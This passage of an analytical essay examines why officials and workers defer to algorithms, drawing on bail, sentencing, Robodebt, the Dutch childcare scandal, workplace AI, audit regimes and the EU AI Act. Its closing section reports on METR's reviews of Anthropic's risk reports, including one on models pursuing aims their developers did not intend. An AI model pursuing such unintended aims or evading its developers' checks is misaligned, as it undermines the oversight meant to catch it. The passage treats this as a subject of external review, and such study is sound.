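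Automation bias is harder to separate from social motives, but some experiments nearly do so. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The radiologists gained little by being able to blame the system, because their answers would not affect any patient or come before a court.

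Expecting to answer for a decision can reduce deference. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who expected to have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors from relying on it. If people always expected an aid to give them cover, these participants should have relied on it more. But they expected someone to check how well they had done. A judge's critics usually know how a case turned out but not whether her decision was reasonable when she made it, so a recommendation is more useful to her as an excuse.

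People might also follow a tool because it looks scientific, even if they know little about how well it works. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey of judges in Virginia, where risk scores come with explicit sentencing recommendations. Only 29 per cent of the judges were very familiar with the tool they used, and 22 per cent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. Even so, Virginia's judges often rejected its recommendations.

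### Judges who overrule the algorithm

If officials had a general habit of deference, bail judges would probably show it, because they decide quickly and fear public mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city handled between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge saw a report that scored the defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and, separately, for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16 per cent of defendants. The judges generally made up their minds from this report before the hearing began.

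Judges did take some notice of the algorithm. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention, though the score that judges saw also rose from 5 to 6 at that point. Yet 54 per cent of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining went free, and 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing stayed in jail.

If judges use the algorithm for cover, they should rarely release a defendant against its advice, because they would have no excuse if he then committed a robbery. The 54 per cent overstates how often they took that risk, though, because Angelova and colleagues counted a defendant as released if the judge set money bail and he paid it. In Albright's model, a judge who sets money bail looks strict whatever happens next. Similarly, the 12 per cent includes defendants who failed to pay bail that the judge may have expected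 them to afford. But the judges could have detained the high-risk defendants outright, with the algorithm's support, and they often chose not to.

To find out whether the judges were right to overrule the algorithm, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases indicate how that whole group would behave. From such comparisons, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm alone had chosen whom to release, at the same release rate as each judge. They held this rate constant because a lenient judge will see more misconduct even if she chooses well.

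The judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 per cent. Around 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by picking their exceptions at random. For most of these judges, too little deference was a bigger problem than too much. The 10 per cent who beat the algorithm overruled it about as often as the others, but in a survey they put more weight on matters it left out, such as mental health, drug use and money. The less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

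Some other officials have overruled algorithms more wisely. An earlier version of the paper, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), mentions a study of child-abuse hotline staff, who were more likely to override a risk score when the software had miscalculated it, an error that people with automation bias would not have noticed.

Deference can also fade. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that the share of Kentucky defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points soon after the 2011 law, as The Intercept (2020) reports. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they can't be used to measure how much of the recommendation's effect survived. Automation bias should have grown as judges got used to the tool, and saving effort would have been as attractive in 2016 as in 2011,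 so neither readily explains the decline. Kentucky kept the tool even as its judges returned to their earlier practices, so its effect on their decisions is unlikely to be the only reason it lasted.

### Why Virginia's judges made exceptions

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found a similar decline in Virginia, which added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. The state wanted to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Nonviolent offenders who narrowly qualified for a recommendation against incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But fewer than half of the offenders with that recommendation avoided incarceration. *Judging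 Risk* also reports that judges varied widely in how they used the scores and disagreed about their value.

Many of the exceptions concerned age. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Introducing the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. According to Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed its recommendations.

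These exceptions don't look like attempts at legitimation or cover, because the judges had a purpose in sentencing that the tool didn't take into account. The tool recommended leniency only for a low risk of reoffending, whereas the judges also cared about how much a nineteen-year-old deserved to suffer. In the later published version of the paper (Stevenson and Doleac 2024), the tool produced no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

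The results for sex offenders better fit the theory that judges use the tool as cover. The tool could only authorise longer sentences for these offenders, but their sentences got shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have served as a "political shield" for a judge who wanted to be lenient. They call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender made notorious by political advertisements in the 1980s. The tool only ranked offenders and gave no reoffending rates, so it could not have done much to shorten sentences by teaching judges that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought.

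The hypothesis is tentative, because Stevenson and Doleac did not test it directly and had relatively few sex offenders to study. Low scores for nonviolent offenders should have given judges the same protection, but these offenders' overall incarceration rate did not fall. Perhaps judges needed less protection in those cases, since the public is more likely to forgive a mistake about a thief than one about a rapist.

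### People who avoid algorithms

In experiments, people sometimes avoid an algorithm even when avoiding it costs them money and nobody will judge them for using it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey paid participants for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and let them tie their pay to either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person.

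People who have not seen an algorithm fail may prefer its advice to a person's. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people revised their estimates more after receiving advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experts relied on the advice less than laypeople, which made them less accurate.

People tend to give up on an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, so it is puzzling when an institution keeps a system it knows makes mistakes. Social benefits could explain this, but official inquiries into two public failures, in Australia and the Netherlands, suggest that money and politics can also be enough to explain it.

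### Robodebt

Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed overpayments from Australians on welfare, used simple arithmetic, not AI. Benefits varied with a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme took annual incomes from the tax office and spread them evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The calculation would assign her $1,000 a fortnight all year, so she would seem to have hidden income the whole time she was on benefits.

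*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts that the Department of Human Services developed the plan and the minister for social services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

Some officials knew about the problems before the scheme started. LSJ reports that in November 2014 the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging income in this way did not comply with the legislation. According to SBS, an Australian broadcaster, the department did not pass the advice on. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes an official at the Department of Human Services who objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy specialists, lawyers or outsiders. A director shared her doubts but felt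 time pressure to push it forward. The legal question was still open inside the department in 2018, when its secretary raised it with the chief counsel, one of the episodes the National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated (NACC, 2026).

By the end of 2016, the public was criticising the scheme heavily, yet the government continued it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Officials who valued the system for making debts look legitimate should have lost interest once so many people distrusted it. The wish to raise money explains the three extra years better, because a debt notice might bring in a payment even if the public distrusted it. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, criticised the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings" in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commission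 recommended that departments record the basis for their assumptions when they propose budget measures of this kind.

The savings did not last, because the government agreed in 2020 to a $1.2 billion settlement with the victims. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the commission's finding that the scheme was a costly failure "in both human and economic terms". But the savings that officials expected are what matter for explaining their behaviour.

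Holmes also found that people had been dishonest and had colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. They were presumably trying to avoid blame, but this was not cover in the sense used here, which involves showing others the advice one followed. These officials had ignored advice and wanted nobody to see it. The automation mattered mainly because it was cheap. Clerks with calculators could have applied the same unlawful rule, but probably not to 381,000 people.

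### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office used a more sophisticated tool, a self-learning model that scored applications for childcare benefit from 2013. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials did not learn why an application had scored highly. This made it hard for them to weigh the score against the rest of the file, which makes deference more likely. But to establish that they deferred, one would need to know how often they cleared applicants the model had flagged.

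Much of the harm came from a rule that had nothing to do with the model. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare bill had to repay the whole benefit, so somebody who was €500 short might owe €10,000. In one notorious case, officials stopped the benefits of more than 200 families because they had themselves come to suspect the childminding agency that the families used.

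People inside the tax office knew something was wrong. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, wrote that the office had acted wrongly in the childminding case and should compensate the parents. The National Ombudsman publicly recommended compensation that August. But the office kept using nationality in the model until 2018, and the all-or-nothing rule lasted until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

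Saving money explains part of this, as in Australia. Amnesty argues that the tax office had a perverse incentive to recover as much as possible, because it had to show its fraud detection was efficient. Avoiding blame also played a part. In 2013, news that Bulgarian gangs had been defrauding the benefits system caused an outcry, and politicians demanded a tougher approach. From then on, a minister could expect more trouble over a fraudster who got away than over an honest parent who fell into debt. This imbalance, which a bail judge also faces, would have pushed officials towards harshness with or without an algorithm.

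The officials' best excuse was that the law required full repayment, and for years the country's highest administrative court agreed. In October 2019, the court reversed itself and held that the office could take a parent's circumstances into account. Officials had treated a harsh reading of the law as a duty, judges had supported them, and each could cite the other as justification. This is much closer to cover than anything the inquiry found about the model. It suggests that a statute can protect officials from blame better than a score can, and that a researcher who looks only at the algorithm may credit it with protection that came from the courts.

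### Workers who follow AI, and workers who explain it

Neither scandal provides much evidence about the AI that people now use at work, which often advises one employee at a time. Some field studies support the explanation that people defer to such systems because they are useful. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies. With the suggestions, agents solved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and less experienced agents gained most. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi. A language model read clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes, but they could ignore the warnings. Clinicians with the model made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without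 it.

These studies measured whether the AI helped, not whether people followed it to avoid blame. Lee and colleagues came closer to that question by visiting 16 American workers and interviewing each for about 90 minutes. Most of the systems were not chatbots. The six doctors used software that flagged possible diagnoses, the five bank employees used automated loan systems, and the five people in management, hiring or shift work used tools that made schedules or recommendations.

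A recruiting director gave the clearest description of cover. His team usually followed the AI's recommendation, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why. Choosing something else, he said, "feels like the decision that needs defending". This pressure could make someone follow a recommendation they think is slightly wrong. But the same rule might be sensible if the system is accurate, since anyone who departs from its recommendation should have a reason. It is unclear from the interview whether his colleagues would have blamed him less for a bad hire that the AI had recommended.

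A worker at a restaurant or shop chain said that when a supervisor came to check and nagged the crew about the scheduling system, they obeyed it for a while and then went back to what they preferred. The simpler explanation is that they were obeying a boss, though people seeking legitimation or cover would also defer more when watched. An experimenter who varies only whether others can see a decision will need to separate these motives, for example by letting colleagues see it but not supervisors.

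Another interviewee, a supply chain analyst, complained that a worker who ignores the system "breaks everything for everyone else". If one person's task depends on another's, both gain from following the same schedule, even if each could think of a better one. The schedule resembles the shared signal in Leeson's model, although here there is no dispute to settle. Coordination also gives managers a reason to keep an imperfect system that most people already follow.

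The doctors had much less trouble disagreeing with the software. Evaluating and overriding it was part of their job, and one radiologist called the human "the gold standard". The bank employees, by contrast, had to face customers with decisions the system had made. One recalled that the system approved one of two friends in very similar circumstances and refused the other, and he could only say that he was sorry. Customers knew that a system had decided but still expected the employee to account for it, so if the system protected anyone from blame, it was someone who didn't deal with customers.

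Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić found similar pressure in a larger field study, which covered banking, recruitment and biotechnology over several years, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). Employers expected workers to justify decisions that AI had made. When workers could not keep learning from the people they explained these decisions to, having to explain them tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer. A worker who has to defend an output every day may come to believe in it, or may find it tiring to defend something she doubts. Either way, she would defer without having sought protection.

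Sixteen interviews in three fields chosen for their contrasts cannot show how common any of this is. Lee and colleagues spoke only to workers, and the managers who bought the systems might have given different reasons. All the doctors used one kind of system and all the bank employees another, so it is hard to tell whether the differences came from the system's role or from the profession.

### Which explanations fit which settings

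No study has measured what share of deference exists for social reasons, and a single figure would mean little, since a doctor with an excellent system and a judge with a crude checklist have different reasons to follow them. The largest effect that might be due to protection from blame is the rise in releases in Kentucky, and even there much of the wider change faded within five years. Social functions seem to explain which outputs people mention and how they decide close cases better than they explain why institutions adopt systems. They are most plausible where the system is not much more accurate than the decision-maker, the decision-maker has real discretion, and one kind of mistake brings far more blame than the other.

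The last column below rates the evidence that people defer, or cite an output, because of the social function.

| Setting | Possible social function | Main rival explanations | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail in Kentucky, 2011–13 | Cover for releasing defendants | Obedience to the legislature, saving effort | Moderate: recommendations changed decisions, but nobody measured expected blame |
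| Bail hearings in four US cities | Legitimation | Partial trust in the scores, lack of time | Moderate for citing scores, weak for following them |
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | Cover for either decision | Judges' own views of risk | Weak: judges often released people against advice |
| Sentencing of sex offenders in Virginia | Cover for leniency | New beliefs about risk | Weak: the pattern fits, but no direct test |
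| Medical diagnosis | Cover against lawsuits | Accuracy, automation bias | Weak: mock jurors punish rejecting correct advice, but few studies test doctors' motives |
| Hiring and scheduling at work | Cover, coordination | Supervision, speed, accuracy | Weak: a handful of interviews |
| Bank lending | Legitimation for the bank | Speed, staff unable to overrule the system | Very weak: no evidence from the banks' managers |
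| Robodebt | Legitimation of debts | Expected savings | Weak: the scheme outlived public trust by three years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Cover | Savings, anti-fraud politics, the law | Weak for the model, stronger for the law and the courts |
| Disputes taken to chatbots or AI arbitrators | Breaking deadlocks | Low cost, curiosity, enforceable awards | Weak: little evidence that losers give way because of the AI |

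## What this means for the demand for oversight

Insiders warned the Australian and Dutch governments early about Robodebt and the childcare benefits system, but acting on the warnings would have cost money and required someone to admit a mistake.

Oversight can be real, meaning that reviewers can find errors and change outcomes, or ceremonial, meaning that it only shows a review took place. An institution that uses AI for its accuracy should want real oversight whenever catching the errors is worth the reviewers' time. An institution that uses AI to make decisions acceptable, or to avoid blame for them, may be better off with ceremonial oversight.

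### What an institution gains and loses

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to detect overpayments and has an officer review every file. The review helps the agency defend its decisions. People often complain that an algorithm misses their particular circumstances, and the agency can tell them, or a court or journalist, that a person read the case. This defense depends on people knowing that the review happened, and hardly at all on how many errors the officer found.

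Finding errors takes up the officer's time and creates other problems for her and the agency. Each reversal is evidence that the system makes mistakes, and people who lost earlier may ask the agency to reopen their cases. Reversals also return responsibility to people, because once claimants know that an officer can change a decision, they can blame her for the decisions she doesn't change.

Suppose the agency repays $2,000 whenever its own officer discovers a wrongful debt. If she misses it, the agency pays $10,000 in refunds and legal costs if the claimant appeals, and nothing otherwise. When 5 per cent of affected claimants appeal, a missed error costs the agency $500 on average, so finding one costs it $1,500 more than missing it. The agency saves money by looking for its own errors only if more than 20 per cent of these claimants would otherwise appeal. This can matter even if nobody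 plans a sham, because managers may notice that the quick review costs less and causes less trouble, and keep it.

If institutions do behave this way, we would expect them to have records with many signatures, short review times and few reversals, and not to publish error rates. Each of these signs also has an innocent explanation, so a researcher would need a further test.

| Sign of ceremonial review | Innocent explanation | Better test |
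|---|---|---|
| Signatures without reasons | Writing reasons takes time | Have reviewers record their own view before they see the output |
| Short review times | The cases are easy, or the agency lacks staff | See whether harder cases get more time, and what managers do with extra money |
| Few reversals | The system is seldom wrong | Add files with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch |
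| No published error rate | Nobody has measured it | Find out whether the agency has avoided measuring it |

Two of these tests come from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and test software. It also points out that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. If a system is wrong in 3 per cent of 2,000 cases, an officer who approves them all lets about 60 errors through. But frequent reversals do not prove that a review is good, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes, since an officer could reverse 60 correct decisions.

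The argument would be wrong about an institution that paid for careful second reviews no outsider could see, reopened old cases when it found a new kind of error, or published its error rate before anyone required it to.

The American health insurer Cigna seems to have behaved as the argument predicts. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's software flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and that company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal. It disputed the report and said the process helped it pay routine claims faster. The software was much simpler than modern AI, and the wish to save money is enough to explain why Cigna used it. But that doesn't explain why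 doctors signed the refusals, since the software could have issued them alone. State rules that expected a doctor to review such refusals would explain the signatures.

### When it pays to overrule the system

Even if an institution wants real oversight, its reviewers have incentives of their own. Suppose that wrongly overruling the AI costs a reviewer 10 units of blame, because the file shows that the system was right. Wrongly following it costs her only 2, because her colleagues would have done the same. If *w* is the probability that the AI is wrong, following it has an expected cost of 2*w* and overruling it has an expected cost of 10(1 − *w*). She gains by overruling it only if

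10(1 − *w*) < 2*w*, or *w* > 10/12.

She will therefore overrule the AI only when it is more than 83 per cent likely to be wrong. If wrongly overruling it and wrongly deferring to it brought equal blame, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

Now suppose she finds 60 files in which the AI seems 70 per cent likely to be wrong, and that her estimates are good. With equal blame, she would overrule the AI in all 60, correcting about 42 decisions and spoiling about 18. With unequal blame, she overrules it in none. She may have read every file carefully, so long review times do not guarantee real oversight.

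McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a burden on the decision-maker whenever she departs from a recommendation, even correctly. Having to write a justification or get a supervisor's approval would be one such burden. If the burden is 1 unit, the reviewer's threshold rises from 83 to about 92 per cent. If it is more than 2, she will follow the AI even when she is certain it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the simple remedy of requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. That would cancel the extra burden, though she would still face the unequal blame.

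Sometimes a reviewer faces more blame for wrongly following the system than for wrongly overruling it, as a bail judge does when an algorithm recommends release. With the two penalties swapped, she will overrule the algorithm whenever it is more than 17 per cent likely to be wrong. Immigration officers at ICE behaved similarly, often overriding recommendations to release people but hardly ever those to detain them. It is therefore too crude to predict that reviewers will rarely reverse the system. They can be expected to reverse it mainly when doing so protects them from blame, and an agency can have many such reversals without protecting anyone it has wrongly detained.

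### What human reviewers achieve

Many laws assume that a person can catch a machine's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction that an institution can avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion. The other seven demanded "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

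Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. People are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations of its output can make them trust it more even when it is mistaken. Police in London overseeing live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. The job is also strange, because an agency adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

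Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems acceptable and protects the people who chose them. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people objected. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of an obviously false facial-recognition match. The police chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, yet he and the three companies behind it all blamed the investigators, who thus became what Elish calls moral crumple zones.

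The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on human discretion in *State v. Loomis* (2016), allowing judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing but not to let it determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that must not change any is useless. A judge could still cite such a score to support a sentence she had already chosen, even though it would not improve accuracy. The court may not have intended this, since appeal courts commonly excuse errors that didn't affect the result.

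Green's evidence shows that oversight often falls short, but it doesn't show that anybody intended this. Legislators may have sincerely believed that people would catch the errors.

More recent work suggests that reviewers do not approve everything. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites several studies from 2025 in which people frequently overrode AI recommendations. In an older laboratory study it describes, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Neither result shows that people correctly identified the AI's errors. Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges often overruled the algorithm and did worse than it would have done alone.

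People can also fail at oversight when they are not trying to avoid blame. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They were confident in their work but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a specific fault. Such mistakes matter widely, since a survey the paper also cites found that 74 per cent of 86 AI systems in use relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

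Lack of time is another ordinary cause. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time a proper review of each one takes, and *C* is the reviewers' available time. An officer who works 35 hours a week can give 175 files 12 minutes each. If the AI produces 500, she has about four minutes for each, whatever the policy requires. The paper cites research on patent examiners, who had less time for each application after a promotion. They then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

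We can therefore learn little about what an institution wants from how busy its reviewer is, but her managers' response may reveal more. They can hire more reviewers, send her only the hardest files, or slow the system down. If they have the money for any of these and still ask her to sign 500 files a week, they probably care more about her signature than her review. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for making AI applications accountable, similarly concludes that oversight depends partly on whether an institution is willing to accept the burden of overriding the system.

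The best evidence on the other side comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (2025) describes an experiment covering 4,681 cases. Teams deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate could consult an algorithm for a randomly chosen set of families. Children in those families later went to hospital less often for conditions associated with maltreatment, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Disparities between groups of children did not grow and may have shrunk. The experiment compared teams' decisions with and without the algorithm, so it shows that a team can use an algorithm well, but not how the team would compare with the algorithm acting alone.

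### Europe's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, not just sign off on their outputs. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits.

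An EU amendment that came into force in July postponed these duties for such uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Companies that build high-risk AI into products already covered by EU safety law have until 2 August 2028. The delay is consistent with institutions being in no hurry for real oversight, but it is equally consistent with the official explanation that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready.

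When the duties do apply, an organisation could formally meet much of Article 14 by showing that its overseer was able to reverse an output. The Act does not specify how long she must spend on a case or require anyone to publish how often she disagreed. If she would get five times as much blame for wrongly overruling the system as for wrongly following it, giving her an override button will not change how sure she needs to be that the system is wrong before she uses it.

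But the Act could also make ceremonial review easier to detect. The supplier of a high-risk system must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, and the organisation using it must normally keep its logs for at least six months. If the logs record the overseer's decisions, a regulator can compare how often she reversed the system with the error rate implied by its stated accuracy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests also checking a sample of the cases in which the reviewer and the machine agreed, where approval without real review would otherwise go undetected.

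### Audits and New York's hiring law

The accounting scholar Michael Power doubted that using outside auditors was enough, even though they should have less reason to protect the institution. His book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) described how audits had spread through British companies, hospitals and universities since the 1980s. Auditors often examined an organisation's own system for checking its work instead of the work itself. This was cheaper and left a neat trail of documents. Meyer and Rowan had likewise expected organisations to turn inspections into ceremonies to protect their appearance of rationality.

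Power thought that audits mainly gave people comfort, and that it was hard to tell how well they worked. When a company collapsed soon after a clean audit, people usually blamed that audit and demanded better ones, much as the Azande blamed a failed consultation and went on trusting the oracle. Power was interpreting a trend, not measuring it. An audit can be a ritual and still detect theft, and people may keep honest accounts because they know auditors are coming.

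In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the software for racial and gender bias every year, and the employer must post the results and tell applicants about the software. If the software recommends 50 per cent of the men who apply and 35 per cent of the women, for example, the audit would report a ratio of 0.7, which is below the 0.8 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. The law does not require the employer to act on a low ratio, and the audit does not have to show whether the software picks good workers.

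For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices on behalf of applicants to 391 employers. They found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used such software. The law also applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and it largely leaves employers to decide whether theirs does. An employer can therefore avoid an outside audit by maintaining that a person oversees the software and really makes the decision.

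Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every audit that employers and software companies had published by early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Most of the audits the students found were favourable. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable audits, because other work suggested that many hiring tools fall below the regulators' threshold. They added that a company's lawyers may consider it safer to ignore the law than to publish evidence that could help a rejected applicant sue.

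The city did little to change that calculation. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city's enforcement agency had found one. The comptroller's December 2025 audit called the agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency may have lacked staff or expertise. Whatever the reason, its low count of violations would have reassured anyone who looked only at that number, until somebody repeated the checks.

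### People who want real checks

The comptroller's auditors had nothing to lose by finding violations, and many other people benefit from finding errors. Even diviners' clients, who believed in the method, wanted its answers checked. The Azande, for example, used a second fowl to check the oracle's first answer.

People harmed by a decision have the strongest motive to check it. Houston's teachers, whose jobs could depend on a secret formula, sued their school district. In 2017, a federal judge let them proceed with their claim that they had no fair way to check their scores, and the district settled by agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The teachers had a union to pay for the case, but a welfare claimant who receives a bill for $900 may not know that she can appeal, or may fear losing her other benefits if she does. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary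 Principle* therefore warns against treating few objections as a sign that people are satisfied.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a comparison of six American welfare systems, records who bears the cost of false positives, such as wrongly suspended benefits. In the example of the benefits agency, whether the agency wants to find its errors depends on who bears this cost. If the law made appeals automatic, or if a lawyer could bring one case on behalf of everyone affected, the agency might have to deal with far more than 20 per cent of its errors. It would then save money by finding them first.

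Insurers and competitors can create the same pressure. A hospital's negligence insurer pays for errors that the hospital's reviewers miss, so it may offer a lower premium for evidence that they catch known mistakes. It may also refuse to cover the AI. A firm that loses a government contract has good reason to look for a fault in the scoring. In Albania, the alleged scheme to rig contracts depended partly on frightening competitors into dropping their complaints, which suggests that the complaints were a threat to it.

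A hospital that wants only to protect itself from lawsuits can still end up funding real oversight. It might pay radiologists to read each scan before seeing the AI's result only because this impressed mock jurors, but some patients would benefit too. Jurors can learn that the extra reading took place, but they cannot easily tell whether it was careful, so the hospital has no reason to pay for careful readings.

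### Changing who assigns and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends for work on the company being audited has a reason to give it good news. Credit-rating agencies have the same conflict of interest, because the borrowers they rate pay their fees. The best test of whether this conflict can be reduced comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than an honest audit would have cost at most of them, so some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.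 The regulator thought the reports were so unreliable that it hardly used them.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed the audit system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. These plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Engineers from independent agencies made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

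In the plants that still chose their own auditors, 29 per cent of the readings falsely showed that the plant met the legal limit, and a suspicious number fell just below it. False passes were 80 per cent less common under the new system. Some auditors worked in both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules, when the plant could no longer dismiss them and somebody might repeat their work. Better auditors therefore do not explain the improvement.

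The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. An honest report put these plants at the most risk, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Accurate audits would probably have reduced pollution less if nobody had been prepared to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, although other evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is easier to audit than most uses of AI, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney a week later and both engineers know what they are measuring.

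### Outside review of AI companies

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its Claude models pose little risk of catastrophe, and it lets METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, review these reports. In May, METR (2026) agreed that a model released that winter was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said that Anthropic's report did not establish this. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

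In a review for METR that October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a later report's section on the danger that models might pursue aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

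This review was more than ceremonial. Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove parts of it, but did neither and prompted only minor changes. Publishing criticism may also serve the company, since readers will give more weight to METR's agreement if they know METR is willing to disagree. But the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so, like Power's auditors, they were largely checking the company's account of its own checks.

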